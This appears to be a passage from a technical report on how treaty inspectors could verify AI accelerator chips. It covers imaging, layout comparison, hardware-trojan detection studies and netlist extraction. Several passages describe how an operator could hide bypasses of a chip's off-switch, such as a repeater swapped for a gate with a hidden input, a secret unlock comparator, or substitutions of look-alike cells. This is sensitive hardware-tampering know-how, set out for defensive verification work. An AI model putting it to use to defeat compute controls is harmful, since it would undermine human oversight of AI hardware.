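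With the wiring gone, the shape of a cell only hints at its function. Courbon's method also uses the cell's width, how often it appears, where it appears and which cells are next to it. A flip-flop is usually the widest cell. A group of 32 identical wide cells close together is probably a 32-bit register or counter. A region may be an encryption accelerator if it has many cells that look like XOR gates, NAND gates and flip-flops, or if it is small and contains a type of cell that is rare elsewhere.

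These remain guesses. The scan covered the whole die, but Courbon demonstrated the cell analysis on only 0.4% of it and wrote that the circuit was too complex to take the statistics further. The method also fails on some designs. One 90-nanometre chip had the same regular pattern of transistors throughout, because its maker set the function entirely in the metal layers. With the metal removed, its blocks all looked alike.

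The statistics help an inspector more in choosing where to look than in confirming a claim. If an undeclared region has the cell mix of an encryption circuit, the operator should explain it. This first pass takes longer on a newer chip. Cells in SMIC's N+3 process are 228 nanometres high, so fitting 29 pixels into that height requires pixels of about 8 nanometres. At that size, a single beam would need about two weeks to image one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die.

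Courbon also proposed comparing the cells on the chip with a Design Exchange Format file, which lists the name and position of every cell but not its internal layout. This could suit a treaty, because an operator might agree to hand over this file but not the full layout. The comparison would catch added, missing or misplaced cells, but not incorrect wiring between them.

### Comparing one module with its design

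An inspector needs the shapes on every layer of a block to check that it matches the declared one. Kimura and colleagues, at the research institute Battelle and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, demonstrated the process on a 130-nanometre memory chip as part of research on detecting tampered chips. They chose one module, a serial peripheral interface, a simple circuit for exchanging data with other chips.

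For the lowest metal layer, the team stitched an 8 by 6 grid of SEM images into one image of the module. Software traced the outline of each wire and converted it into a polygon, which is how layout files store shapes. After doing this for all the layers, the team subtracted the original layout from the recovered one, leaving only the differences.

The differences were real but harmless. The foundry had added fill, small pieces of metal that keep each layer flat during polishing, and the designers' file did not contain it. An inspector who treated every difference as a violation would accuse an honest operator, so the declared layout has to be the final version the foundry used to make its masks. With an earlier version, the operator could also dismiss a suspicious shape as fill. The inspector can test that claim by checking whether the shape touches any wire or via, since fill normally connects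 to nothing.

Software can also produce a netlist of the module from the recovered shapes and check whether it is logically equivalent to the intended circuit. This second check is useful because a wire a few nanometres out of place doesn't matter if it still connects the same cells. However, mistakes in polishing or imaging carry through to the netlist, and Kimura and colleagues regard those early stages as perhaps the most critical.

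Choosing a small module shortens the imaging but not the delayering. When Patel and colleagues adapted the method to the same kind of module in a 45-nanometre process, they had to expose all 24 layers, as for a whole chip. They needed a different mix of polishing and etching as they worked down. The laboratory saves effort mainly because only the area over the module has to be flat. To trace wires out of the module as well, it needs a flat surface along the whole route, so it has to decide whether to trace them before it removes the first layer. Even a good match can miss very small changes inside the block, such as altered doping, which doesn't change the shapes.

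### Zooming in with X-rays

With X-rays, an inspector can choose a region after seeing an overview, and can go back for another look. *Chip Scan* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020) describes how the instrument covered in *LamNI* can zoom in on part of a 16-nanometre chip. The instrument takes its X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, and records how they scatter as they pass through the chip at many positions and angles. Software then calculates a three-dimensional image from the scattering patterns. The holder takes a chip up to 12 mm on each side, and the operator can select any part of it to image at a chosen resolution.

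The overview covered a square 300 micrometres wide at a resolution of 500 nanometres and took 30 hours. The close-up covered a circle 40 micrometres across at 19 nanometres and took 60 hours. One of Petrie's off-switch blocks, about 20 micrometres wide, would fit inside that circle with some of the surrounding wires. At the same speed, an overview of 800 square millimetres would take 30 years, so an inspector would do better to find the block in an infrared photograph and use X-rays only for the close-up.

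Holler and colleagues then digitally sliced the three-dimensional image to expose the lowest metal layer, and confirmed that the connections in part of that layer matched the layout file. To test whether software could find a mismatch, they replaced a small patch of wiring in the file with a false pattern, and the software located it. It could also detect a patch where the wiring was missing. Both differences are large, so the test doesn't show that the software would detect one extra via.

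A resolution of 19 nanometres is too coarse for the finest wires of a 5-nanometre-generation chip, which are about 15 nanometres wide. In 2024 a team at the same Swiss synchrotron reached 4 nanometres on a commercial 7-nanometre chip. They took many short exposures instead of one long one, which let them correct for a slight wobble in the beam. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), collecting the data took 40 hours, and upgrading the synchrotron could in theory cut that to one.

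That image covered a tiny volume. At the team's rate of 14,000 resolution elements per second, 40 hours of imaging covers about 130 cubic micrometres, or a cube 5 micrometres on each side. An off-switch block 20 micrometres square with 3 micrometres of fine wiring (1,200 cubic micrometres) would take more than two weeks. The upgrade would cut that to about nine hours if it brings the full improvement. The 4-nanometre result also came from tomography, which uses a small pillar cut from the chip, whereas the earlier zoom worked on a flat piece. An inspector who wants the finest resolution may therefore have to cut the block out rather than leave its surroundings in place.

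X-ray ptychography still lacks the throughput for large-scale chip inspection, according to *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). The team plans to save time by exploiting the flat, layered structure of chips. In *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (January 2026), Holler reported that the upgraded beamline had entirely new optics, but he still gave 4 nanometres as the resolution achieved.

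Few countries have a suitable synchrotron, and an operator may not want its chips to travel to one. A laboratory instrument would avoid both problems. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. They estimated that less than two hours would have given a similar image. Their previous detector had needed about 240 hours. But preparing the sample destroyed the chip, because they thinned it from both sides until only six layers of circuitry and less than 9 micrometres of silicon were left.

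### A guarantee processor as the target

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes in some detail a block that treaty inspectors might have to check. It proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, or accelerator. This processor would monitor the accelerator's work, check it against agreed rules and, in some versions, stop it. A sealed enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. No inspector has examined such a device, so the list of things to check has to come from the proposed design.

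Confirming that the declared block is present may be difficult if it is a processor that the chip already has. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 small general-purpose cores on each of its AI chips, all based on the open RISC-V architecture. An inspector might find dozens of similar blocks and have to follow their wires to identify the right one.

To make a match easier to check, the proposal suggests publishing the processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The processor would ideally be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, so it could cover several square millimetres. Imaging the fine layers of that area would take about two days of beam time. Another suggestion is to run the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose owner sets its logic after manufacture by loading a configuration. An FPGA's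 repeated structure makes physical changes easier to spot, but an image shows only blank, reprogrammable cells, so the inspector would have to read the configuration electrically.

Most of the remaining questions are about the boundary. The strongest version of the proposal places the guarantee processor's "interlock" on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. Taken together with the other requirements in the proposal, this gives a list of wires to trace:

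| Wires | Where they should lead | What happens if they lead elsewhere | Test on a working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and instructions | From the external links to the interlock, then to the accelerator | The processor watches harmless traffic while the real work takes another route | Send known data and compare it with the processor's log |
| Stop signal | From the processor to the logic that starts work on the compute units | The processor notices a violation but can't act | Withhold permission and see whether work stops |
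| Clock | From a time source that the operator can't slow down | A temporary licence never expires | Compare the chip's time with an outside clock |
| Random numbers | From a source of physical noise to the circuit that makes keys | The operator can predict the keys | Switch the chip on repeatedly and look for repeats |
| Updates | From program memory through the signature check | The operator can install its own rules | Offer an unsigned update and an outdated one |
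| Encryption keys | From the processor to the encryption circuits on the links | Chips can exchange data without approval | Try to link the chip to an unapproved one |
| Reset, power and test access | To declared pads only | The operator can freeze the processor or rewrite its memory | Try each declared pad |

Tests and images complement each other differently in each row. Switching the chip on repeatedly would have exposed the Mifare card's generator, but not one that stretches a secret starting value into a long series of numbers, because its output can pass every statistical test. To check for that, the inspector has to follow the wire back and find a circuit that collects physical noise. For updates, a test can cover what images miss. The signature check depends on stored keys and firmware that images may not show, but offering the chip a false update tests the whole process at once.

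The stop signal may be a single wire, but a long wire on a large die runs through repeaters, small cells that refresh the signal, typically every few hundred micrometres. Someone could replace one repeater with a gate that has a second, hidden input. The stop signal would work in every test until that input blocked it. The inspector therefore has to image each repeater at full resolution and follow the wire past the edge of the compute units, to a gate where the stop signal overrides all other inputs.

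The number of data wires depends on where the interlock sits. *Technical Options* gives approximate data rates for an H100 of 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe (the link that leads to the wider network), 900 over NVLink (which connects nearby accelerators) and 3,000 to the chip's high-bandwidth memory. If each wire on the die carries a billion bits per second, these connections need about 1,000, 7,200 and 24,000 wires, respectively. The wires run side by side in regular bundles, so an inspector can follow a whole bundle and count the wires at each end.

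An interlock on the PCIe link alone would leave the 7,200 NVLink wires unguarded. Designers could give NVLink its own interlock or seal several accelerators in one enclosure so that their NVLink connections stay inside. With a sealed enclosure, the inspector has to check the cables and circuit boards inside it as well as the die.

*Technical Options* lists several places for the interlock: on the accelerator's own die, on a small separate die beside it, in the memory stacks, or in a separate component such as the network card. A separate chip is smaller and simpler to inspect, and its maker doesn't have to reveal the accelerator's design, but it is easier to disconnect. Putting the interlock on the accelerator's die makes tampering harder and means one sample contains everything the inspector needs, but the operator's most secret circuits surround it.

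An interlock that is the only way into the accelerator would also make some bypasses quicker to look for. A designer could leave a narrow strip around the accelerator's logic that only declared wires cross. On an 800-square-millimetre die, a strip 10 micrometres wide and 110 mm long has an area of 1.1 square millimetres, and a single beam could image ten fine layers of it in about 12 hours. Any undeclared wire across the strip would be a possible bypass. Imaging the strip would reveal a second data route from outside, but not a hidden circuit within the enclosed logic that ignores the stop signal, or one concealed in a declared crossing.

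The companion study *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that inspectors take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They would first test how the devices behave, then check that tampering makes them disable themselves, and finally image the chips in detail, possibly only some of them because of the cost. Since the tests include triggering a self-destruct mechanism, inspectors should make sure that it doesn't damage the circuits they want to image, or use different devices for the two steps.

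If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, a one-in-a-thousand sample would include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The inspectors would catch the attacker only if they recognised the alteration. If they image only the guarantee processor and the attacker has added a data path on the other side of the die, they could examine the altered chip and still pass it.

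## Comparing one whole layer with the declared layout

Images of the security module alone won't reveal an extra data path that an operator has hidden elsewhere on the die. An inspector can look for such a path by imaging a single layer across the entire die and comparing it with the declared layout. The best layer is usually the one that contains the standard cells, because an extra function normally needs extra or different cells. The layout gives the type of cell at every position, so the inspector doesn't have to trace wires or recover a netlist. The comparison covers the same area as full extraction but only one of the layers.

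The evidence comes from research on detecting tampered chips. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues noted in *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, that nobody had reported a hidden change in a chip in actual use. Laboratories therefore have to practise on changes they plant themselves.

### Imaging and sorting the cells

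Standard cells lie under all the wiring, so a laboratory can reach them from the back of the die by removing only silicon. Puschner and colleagues removed most of this silicon with a computer-controlled milling machine and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide. In an SEM image of the exposed surface, the contacts are bright dots, the insulating trenches between transistors are grey and the silicon is dark. Most cell types have their own pattern of dots.

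The microscope records the surface as several thousand small images. The images published in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) overlap by 10% so that software can match the edges and stitch them together. With that overlap in both directions, the microscope records about 23% more pixels than it would without overlap.

The analyst then lines up the stitched image with the layout. An image taken from the back is a mirror image of the drawing, and it may also be rotated. Filler cells, the blank cells that designers put in the gaps between logic cells, look darker than their neighbours and help to show which way round the image is. Puschner and colleagues found that stitching errors had distorted the image into a slight trapezoid, which rotating and scaling could not correct. They used a perspective transformation, the same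 operation that straightens a photograph of a page taken at an angle. On their 28-nanometre chip the average cell covered only 0.66 square micrometres, so an alignment error of one micrometre could lead the analyst to cut out the wrong cell.

Once the image and the layout are aligned, software cuts each cell out of the image and applies one of two tests. Where the layout shows a filler cell, the software looks for contacts. If it finds several, the chip has a working cell there instead. Where the layout shows a logic cell, the software compares the cell's picture with that of another cell of the same declared type and flags the cell if the pictures differ too much. If two types look similar, the software can reduce each picture to the positions of its contacts and compare those instead.

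Neither test requires information about what any cell does. The published design files contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label, which is the same for all cells of one type. An operator could give inspectors a file like this without revealing any wiring.

However, comparing cells only with others of the same label misses the case where every cell with that label is the same wrong cell. *EVHA* proposes that the designer use empty space on the chip for a small test circuit containing every type of cell. A self-test checks within seconds that those cells perform the right logic, and their images then serve as references for the rest of the die. Under a treaty, the operator would have to include this circuit before manufacture, and inspectors would have to make sure that the self-test exercises the cells they image.

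### Forty planted changes

The four chips in the study by Puschner and colleagues came from one researcher's doctoral work, so the team had the finished chips and their original design files. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the team couldn't alter the chips after manufacture, so one researcher altered the design files and the others searched for the differences without knowing where they were. Altering the files is a fair substitute for tampering with the chip, because either way the chip and the file differ at one spot.

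Each chip had ten changes at random positions. In four of them, the file showed a filler cell where the chip had a logic cell, which simulates an added cell. In the other six, the file showed a different logic cell of the same size, which simulates a replaced one. (An early slide from the team's talk gives these numbers the other way round, but the results and the description of the dataset agree on four and six.)

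| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area imaged | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
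| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the detection software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 cells. A person who spent ten seconds on each could check them all in an hour and a half.

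The perfect score for added cells is encouraging for inspectors, because an operator who wants an undeclared function will often need extra logic, and the blank spaces between cells are an obvious place to put it. Added cells are also easier to find than replaced ones, because a working cell has contacts and a filler cell doesn't, while two logic cells may differ by only a few dots.

Six replaced cells per chip are too few to establish a detection rate. Finding three of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%, and even finding all 18 on the three older chips is compatible with a rate of only 85%. But a hidden change may involve several cells, and the inspector has to find only one of them. If each replaced cell had an independent 50% chance of escaping detection, a change involving five would go unnoticed about 3% of the time. However, the team picked the planted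 changes at random. An operator would have good reason to choose the cells that are hardest to tell apart, which would make the chances of escaping higher and no longer independent.

A single speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum. Debris affected 161 cells across the four chips, which may account for nearly a third of the false alarms. The researchers suggested working in a clean room with a microscope designed for imaging chips. An inspector could also image a second copy of the chip, since dust would settle in different places. If dust hid cells at the same rate on two copies of a die with 1.2 billion cells, it would hide only about three of the same cells on both.

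### From one square millimetre to a large die

At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, imaging one layer of an 800-square-millimetre die would take one microscope about 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years. This is about 34 times the earlier estimate of 37 days, which assumed that the beam records ten million pixels a second without interruption.

The 30,000 hours reflect one laboratory's equipment and settings. The same area would take about 10,000 hours at the rate for the 65-nanometre chip and 40,000 at the rate for the 40-nanometre chip, although the 40-nanometre chip has larger features than the 28-nanometre one. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives times from a few minutes to almost 31 days for imaging a 130-nanometre chip 1.5 millimetres on each side, depending on the magnification, the number of pixels in each image and the time the beam spends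 on each pixel. Faster settings give noisier or coarser images, which increases the risk of missing a replaced cell.

Faster instruments would make more of a difference:

| Equipment | Basis for the estimate | Time for one layer of 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SEM | Measured on the 28 nm chip | 30,000 hours |
| Thirty ordinary SEMs | The same rate, divided among them | 1,000 hours, or six weeks |
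| The system proposed in *EVHA* | Goal of scanning a 16 mm² chip in less than a day | Less than 50 days |
| 91-beam SEM | Maker's figure | One day |
| 331-beam SEM | One image that took 0.6 seconds | Three to four hours, plus time to move the sample |

The two multi-beam figures are speeds reported by ZEISS and by Nickell and Zeidler for their machines, and neither comes from a search for hidden changes. *Speeding up Chip Layer Imaging with a Multi-Beam SEM* (2019) reports that preliminary tests succeeded in processing such images for reverse engineering, so software can work with them. A full test would have to show that the machines can tell similar cells apart when imaging a large die from the back at full speed.

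Thirty ordinary microscopes could share the work only if the laboratory gave each one its own copy of the chip or cut a die into pieces. With separate copies, the laboratory would again have to assume that they are identical. Cutting a die destroys the cells along each cut.

As imaging gets faster, checking false alarms takes up a larger share of the time. The 28-nanometre chip produced 360 false alarms on less than a square millimetre. An 800-square-millimetre die with the same cell density and error rate would produce about 300,000. At ten seconds each, one person would need five months of full-time work to check them. A 5-nanometre-generation chip has many more cells per square millimetre, so it would probably produce more.

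### Cells that look alike from the back

The three misses on the 28-nanometre chip could have happened because the images were too poor or because the cells really looked the same. A better microscope would solve only the first problem. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* describes a reanalysis of the same images, meant to distinguish between the two causes.

The researchers first removed as much noise as they could. For each type of cell they took 50 copies, lined them up and kept only the contacts that appeared in most of them. Dust or a faint spot in one copy then no longer mattered. This gave them a clean pattern for each type, and they compared the patterns of cells that had the same width but different logic:

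similarity = matching contacts ÷ (matching contacts + contacts without a match)

Two cells with 12 matching contacts and 4 unmatched contacts have a similarity of 12 ÷ 16, or 0.75. A similarity of 1 means that the patterns are identical.

They also used the patterns to build a new test for replaced cells. The earlier software flagged cells that fitted their declared type badly, whereas the new test flags a cell only if it fits some other type clearly better. A stray bright spot is less likely to cause a false alarm under the new test, because it makes a cell fit every type worse.

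| | 90 nm chip | 65 nm chip | 40 nm chip | 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between two types | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Highest similarity | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairs with identical contacts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells missed, original method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells missed, new method | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
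| False alarms, original method | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False alarms, new method | 30 | more than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed, so better software was enough to fix those misses. The researchers' figures show fewer false alarms on only two of the four chips, although their text says three. On the 65-nanometre chip, the software mistook bright flaws in the images for contacts. The original method worked better there because it compares whole pictures, and the researchers recommend using the two methods together. Using the new method, at its rate for the 28-nanometre chip, with the original test for added cells would produce about 90,000 false alarms on an 800-square-millimetre die instead of 300,000.

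The method found every planted change, but it could miss others. All four cell libraries (the sets of standard cells available to a designer) contain at least one pair of cell types that have different logic but look the same or nearly the same from the back. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. The researchers tested what would happen if one cell in a pair replaced the other, and their method was little or no help for pairs with identical contacts. Sharper images of the same kind would not help much, because the researchers had already averaged out the noise. Some of these pairs differ slightly in their insulating trenches, but it is unclear whether an analyst could rely on this difference to identify a single cell.

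The extent of this limit is known. The five identical pairs on the 28-nanometre chip involve nine types of cell, which by the researchers' counts make up about 9,600 of the chip's 1.47 million cells, or 0.7%. An inspector could list these cells and state that the comparison covers the other 99.3%. On a die of 800 square millimetres with the same mix, the list would have about eight million entries, too many to check individually by a slower method. The inspector can't ignore them either, because the researchers showed, in a design that nobody manufactured, that a handful of such substitutions could remove a small processor's access controls.

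The researchers expect more look-alike cells in newer processes, because cells there have more regular patterns. Their data support this only weakly. The 28-nanometre library has the most identical pairs, but the 65-nanometre library has none and the older 90-nanometre library has one. They also cite a separate study that found no identical patterns in a 55-nanometre library. These libraries are several generations older than those used for AI chips, so inspectors would have to repeat the analysis on a current one. That would take little work compared with the rest of the inspection. The analysis for the 28-nanometre chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of checking by hand, and the patterns can be reused for every chip built from the same library.

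### Avoiding look-alike cells

The simplest remedy is to leave the look-alikes out of the design. The researchers redesigned a small 28-nanometre processor without the nine types and found that its area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. Someone at the factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design, so the comparison would expose it. A treaty could require future chips to omit the look-alikes, though existing chips would still contain them. Inspectors could check compliance by running software on the declared layout, if they know what each type of cell looks like.

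The researchers also asked the companies that create cell libraries to adopt a design rule requiring a minimum visible difference between cells. This would help every chip that uses the library, and only a few companies would have to do the work. Their recommendation to protect design files from tampering on the way to the factory is less useful for a treaty, because it stops an outsider from changing the file, while an inspector is worried about the operator itself.

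### What other layers would add

An inspector could look at a second layer to tell similar-looking cells apart. The lowest metal layer, which the laboratory reaches from the front after removing all the wiring above it, reveals differences between some cells with similar contacts. But according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, it shows little or no difference between the cells that are hardest to tell apart. Special SEM techniques can make doping visible and might distinguish some of these cells, but getting uniform quality across an entire die would be expensive and difficult. An inspector might therefore use these techniques only on a sample of the cells on the list.

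If an operator changes only how the cells connect to each other, the cell layer still matches the declared layout. Comparing the wiring layers with the layout would reveal the change without requiring the inspector to recover a netlist. But each of the finest wiring layers takes about as long to image as the cell layer. Ten of them would take ten days with a 91-beam microscope, and the laboratory would also have to remove the layers one by one from the front. An inspector who can image only a few should choose those that carry the connections in question, such as the ones between an off-switch and the logic it controls.

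Doping is a harder problem under a treaty than in the published research. The reanalysis considered only an attacker who swaps one ready-made cell for another, which a single employee with access to the files could do. The researchers left out factories that alter the manufacturing process, and wrote that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited control. A state that runs its own chip factory is much closer to having that control than a lone employee is. Electrical tests can catch only some of the changes that leave no visible trace.

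### Which claims a match can settle

If the whole cell layer matches the declared layout, an inspector can confirm several claims that an AI treaty might contain: all the declared compute units and security modules are present, every cell is of its declared type (apart from possible look-alikes), and the blank spaces contain no extra logic. For the design with thousands of off-switch blocks on each chip, the inspector could confirm that every block is present, but not that it connects to the logic it should control.

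The comparison depends on the declared layout being harmless, which the studies of tampered chips assume. Sisejkovic and colleagues treat the design's owner as trusted and explicitly exclude the case of a customer who distrusts the owner, which may be a treaty inspector's position.

Comparing a chip with its declared layout does not flag a function that was part of the design from the start, at any resolution or on any number of layers. If the operator's engineers included a second test port that can load instructions past the off-switch, the port would be in the layout, the factory would build it as drawn, and the comparison would find no difference.

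The comparison is still useful. If every layer of the chip matches the layout, auditors can use software to search the file for the test port, much as Petrie proposes for the off-switch design. If only the cell layer matches, they can rely on the file for the cells but not for the wires. In both cases, the operator must hand over the full layout. Sharing only outlines and anonymous labels reveals much less of the design, but then auditors can't tell from the file what the chip does.

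Inspectors who get no layout need something else to compare the chip with. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that physical inspection commonly relies on a trusted image or layout, and that interpretation becomes subjective and error-prone without one. A trusted chip can provide that image. The University of Florida lecture describes thinning a known good chip and a suspect one from the back, imaging both, and having software mark where they differ.

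A treaty inspectorate doesn't start with a known good chip, but it could create one by putting a single die through full extraction and reviewing the result. It could then compare the cell layers of other dies from the same production run with that die's. Inspectors would do the full extraction and review once per design, and each further die would need a day on a 91-beam microscope. This would catch an operator who mixes altered chips into a batch of unaltered ones, as long as the alteration shows in the cell layer and the inspectors pick one of the altered chips.

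## Questions that need the complete netlist

An inspectorate that wants a known good chip has to put at least one die through full extraction and recover its complete netlist. Some treaty claims need the same work even if nobody plans to check further copies:

- No path on the chip bypasses a required control, such as an off-switch.
- The chip has no undeclared function.
- A chip that comes without a trustworthy declared layout does what the operator claims.

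Evidence on full extraction comes mostly from research on tampered chips and hardware reverse engineering, with a little from commercial teardown companies. The argument for using it in a treaty comes from arms-control theory.

### Why every connection matters

Software can look for a way around the off-switch by deleting the gates that the switch controls, then searching for any remaining path from the chip's inputs to its compute units, following each wire in the direction its signal travels. The search is easy because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of wires. But the netlist has to be complete, since a single missing wire could be the bypass.

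An undeclared function can be tiny. Suppose a circuit compares every incoming 64-bit number with a secret value and unlocks the chip when they match. It needs roughly a hundred simple gates, which would fill a square 2 micrometres wide at the density of an H100. Testers trying a billion numbers a second would need almost 600 years to try every possible value. An operator could also add a function by rewiring gates that already have a declared purpose, so a list of the chip's cells isn't enough to rule out undeclared functions.

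Without a trusted layout for comparison, the inspector has to work out the chip's behaviour from its circuit. Two chips with identical gates can do entirely different things if their wires differ.

### From images to a netlist

Karadağ and colleagues divide the work into sample preparation, imaging, stitching and stacking, segmentation, and netlist extraction. Laboratories often first sacrifice one chip by cutting through all its layers. The cross-section shows the material and thickness of each layer, which helps them choose how to remove it. When they image the metal layers of the next chip, they prefer a detector that picks up electrons scattered back from the sample, because it makes the metal stand out from the insulation. A detector sensitive to surface relief shows transistor gates better.

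Once software has stitched each layer's images together, it stacks the layers by picking reference points on neighbouring ones and warping the images until the points line up. The lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are 32.5 nanometres apart, so if the via layer is off by that distance, the software will connect every via in the area to the wrong wire. On a die 30 millimetres wide, that distance is about a millionth of the width.

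The next step is segmentation, in which software classifies each pixel as wire, via, transistor or insulation. According to Karadağ and colleagues, people originally did this by crawling over printed images. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that neural networks such as U-Net now outperform traditional image processing, but that noise, uneven image quality and complicated structures still cause mistakes.

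A neural network also needs many labelled examples, and labelling chip images by hand is slow. Some researchers have generated artificial images from layout files, which supply the correct labels. Others have adapted SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model from Meta. A model trained on one chip often does poorly on another, because the shapes and materials differ. Treaty inspectors could train their software on the operator's declared layout, but the software might then learn to fill in unclear parts of an image from that layout.

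Small segmentation errors can matter more than large ones. A gap a few pixels wide can cut a wire in two, and a bridge a few pixels wide can join two wires that should be separate, while thousands of wrong pixels along a rough edge may leave the circuit unchanged. Pixel accuracy doesn't measure this difference. Karadağ and colleagues recommend counting only the errors that change the circuit electrically, but few researchers do.

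Software can recognise the standard cells by comparing the images with a library of reference pictures, though cells that look alike can be recorded in the netlist as the wrong type. If nobody has a library for the manufacturing process, the software can find the individual transistors, trace how they connect and search for groups that form known gates. It then follows each wire from the output of one cell, up and down through the vias, to the inputs of others. The finished netlist has no names and no division into blocks.

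### What laboratories have extracted

Published work is far from extracting the full circuit of an AI chip. Karadağ and colleagues compared the process generations in 40 papers on chip reverse engineering and found that most dealt with the 180- to 28-nanometre generations, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. They could reproduce key results from only seven of the 187 papers in their review, largely because few came with usable software and data.

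Udelhoven and colleagues examined a 14-nanometre chip, among the most advanced in the open literature, but recovered only part of its layout and no netlist of the whole chip. The RESEC project, whose partners included the chip maker Infineon, aimed to develop a complete reverse-engineering process for chips at 40 nanometres and below (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025). Torrance and James described a rare published example of a laboratory annotating all of a chip's digital logic, in this case for a chip with 12,000 gates.

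Commercial laboratories may be able to do more. Pawlowicz (2016) gave the conference talk *Large Scale Integrated Circuit Schematic Reconstruction Below 14 nm* for TechInsights. The company sells circuit extraction as a service, which it says covers transistor structures and the wiring between them (TechInsights, *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering*). Customers rarely publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how large the extracted circuits are or how many errors they contain.

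### Recovering meaning from the gates

An inspector with a correct netlist of an unknown chip doesn't yet know what the chip does. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe netlist extraction as fairly well understood but see many open questions in the analysis that follows. Researchers haven't agreed on what a written account of a fully understood chip would look like.

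Analysts usually begin by splitting the netlist into smaller pieces. Gates in the same block tend to have many connections to each other and few to the outside, so software can cut the circuit where connections are sparse. It can also start from the flip-flops and group them into registers. If 32 flip-flops share a control signal and feed the same group of flip-flops further on, they probably form one 32-bit register, which stores a whole number or "word".

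The next task is to determine what the logic between the registers does. Software can compare each piece with a library of known circuits, such as adders and multipliers. Comparing the arrangement of gates fails if the designer built the same function slightly differently. Comparing the function itself avoids that problem, but the software must know which wire carries which bit. A 32-bit word has about 10³⁵ possible orders, too many to try. Karadağ and colleagues describe a shortcut for arithmetic circuits. In an adder, the lowest input bit can affect every bit of the sum through carries, whereas the highest affects only the top bit, so the number of outputs each wire influences shows its position.

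This works best on the regular parts of a chip, which often contain most of its gates. Azriel and colleagues warn against judging a tool by the share of gates it identifies, because the small, irregular control logic probably holds more of the information. This is a serious gap for an inspector, because control logic decides when an off-switch applies and could easily contain a bypass.

Much control logic takes the form of state machines, circuits that move between a fixed set of conditions such as "locked" and "licensed". To find them, software looks for flip-flops whose outputs feed back into their own inputs, but ordinary counters have such loops too. One tool in the survey, fastRELIC, identified control registers in designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates with an accuracy between 24% and 100%, depending on the design. Once an analyst has found the right flip-flops, the simplest way to map the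 machine is to try every input in every state:

number of trials = number of states × 2^(number of inputs)

Testing every case for a machine with 100 states and 20 inputs takes about 100 million trials, which a computer can run quickly. With 60 inputs it takes 10²⁰ trials, so analysts have to reason about the logic without trying every case.

*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how researchers have moved from manual study towards machine learning. The most recent work uses large language models. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes a program that starts from a netlist with every name removed. For each group of related flip-flops, the program collects all the logic that determines the group's next value and gives it to a separate AI agent, which rewrites the gates as a few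 lines of readable code. A formal tool then either proves that the code and the gates always behave alike or produces an input on which they differ, in which case the agent tries again. Other agents combine the pieces, and the tool checks the assembled code against the original netlist.

A result counted as a success only if the tool proved it correct and the code had eliminated more than 60% of the netlist's basic logic operations. The method succeeded on 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when a model received the whole netlist at once. The final version handled circuits of up to 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered part of an Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one of two attempts, at a model cost of about $25.

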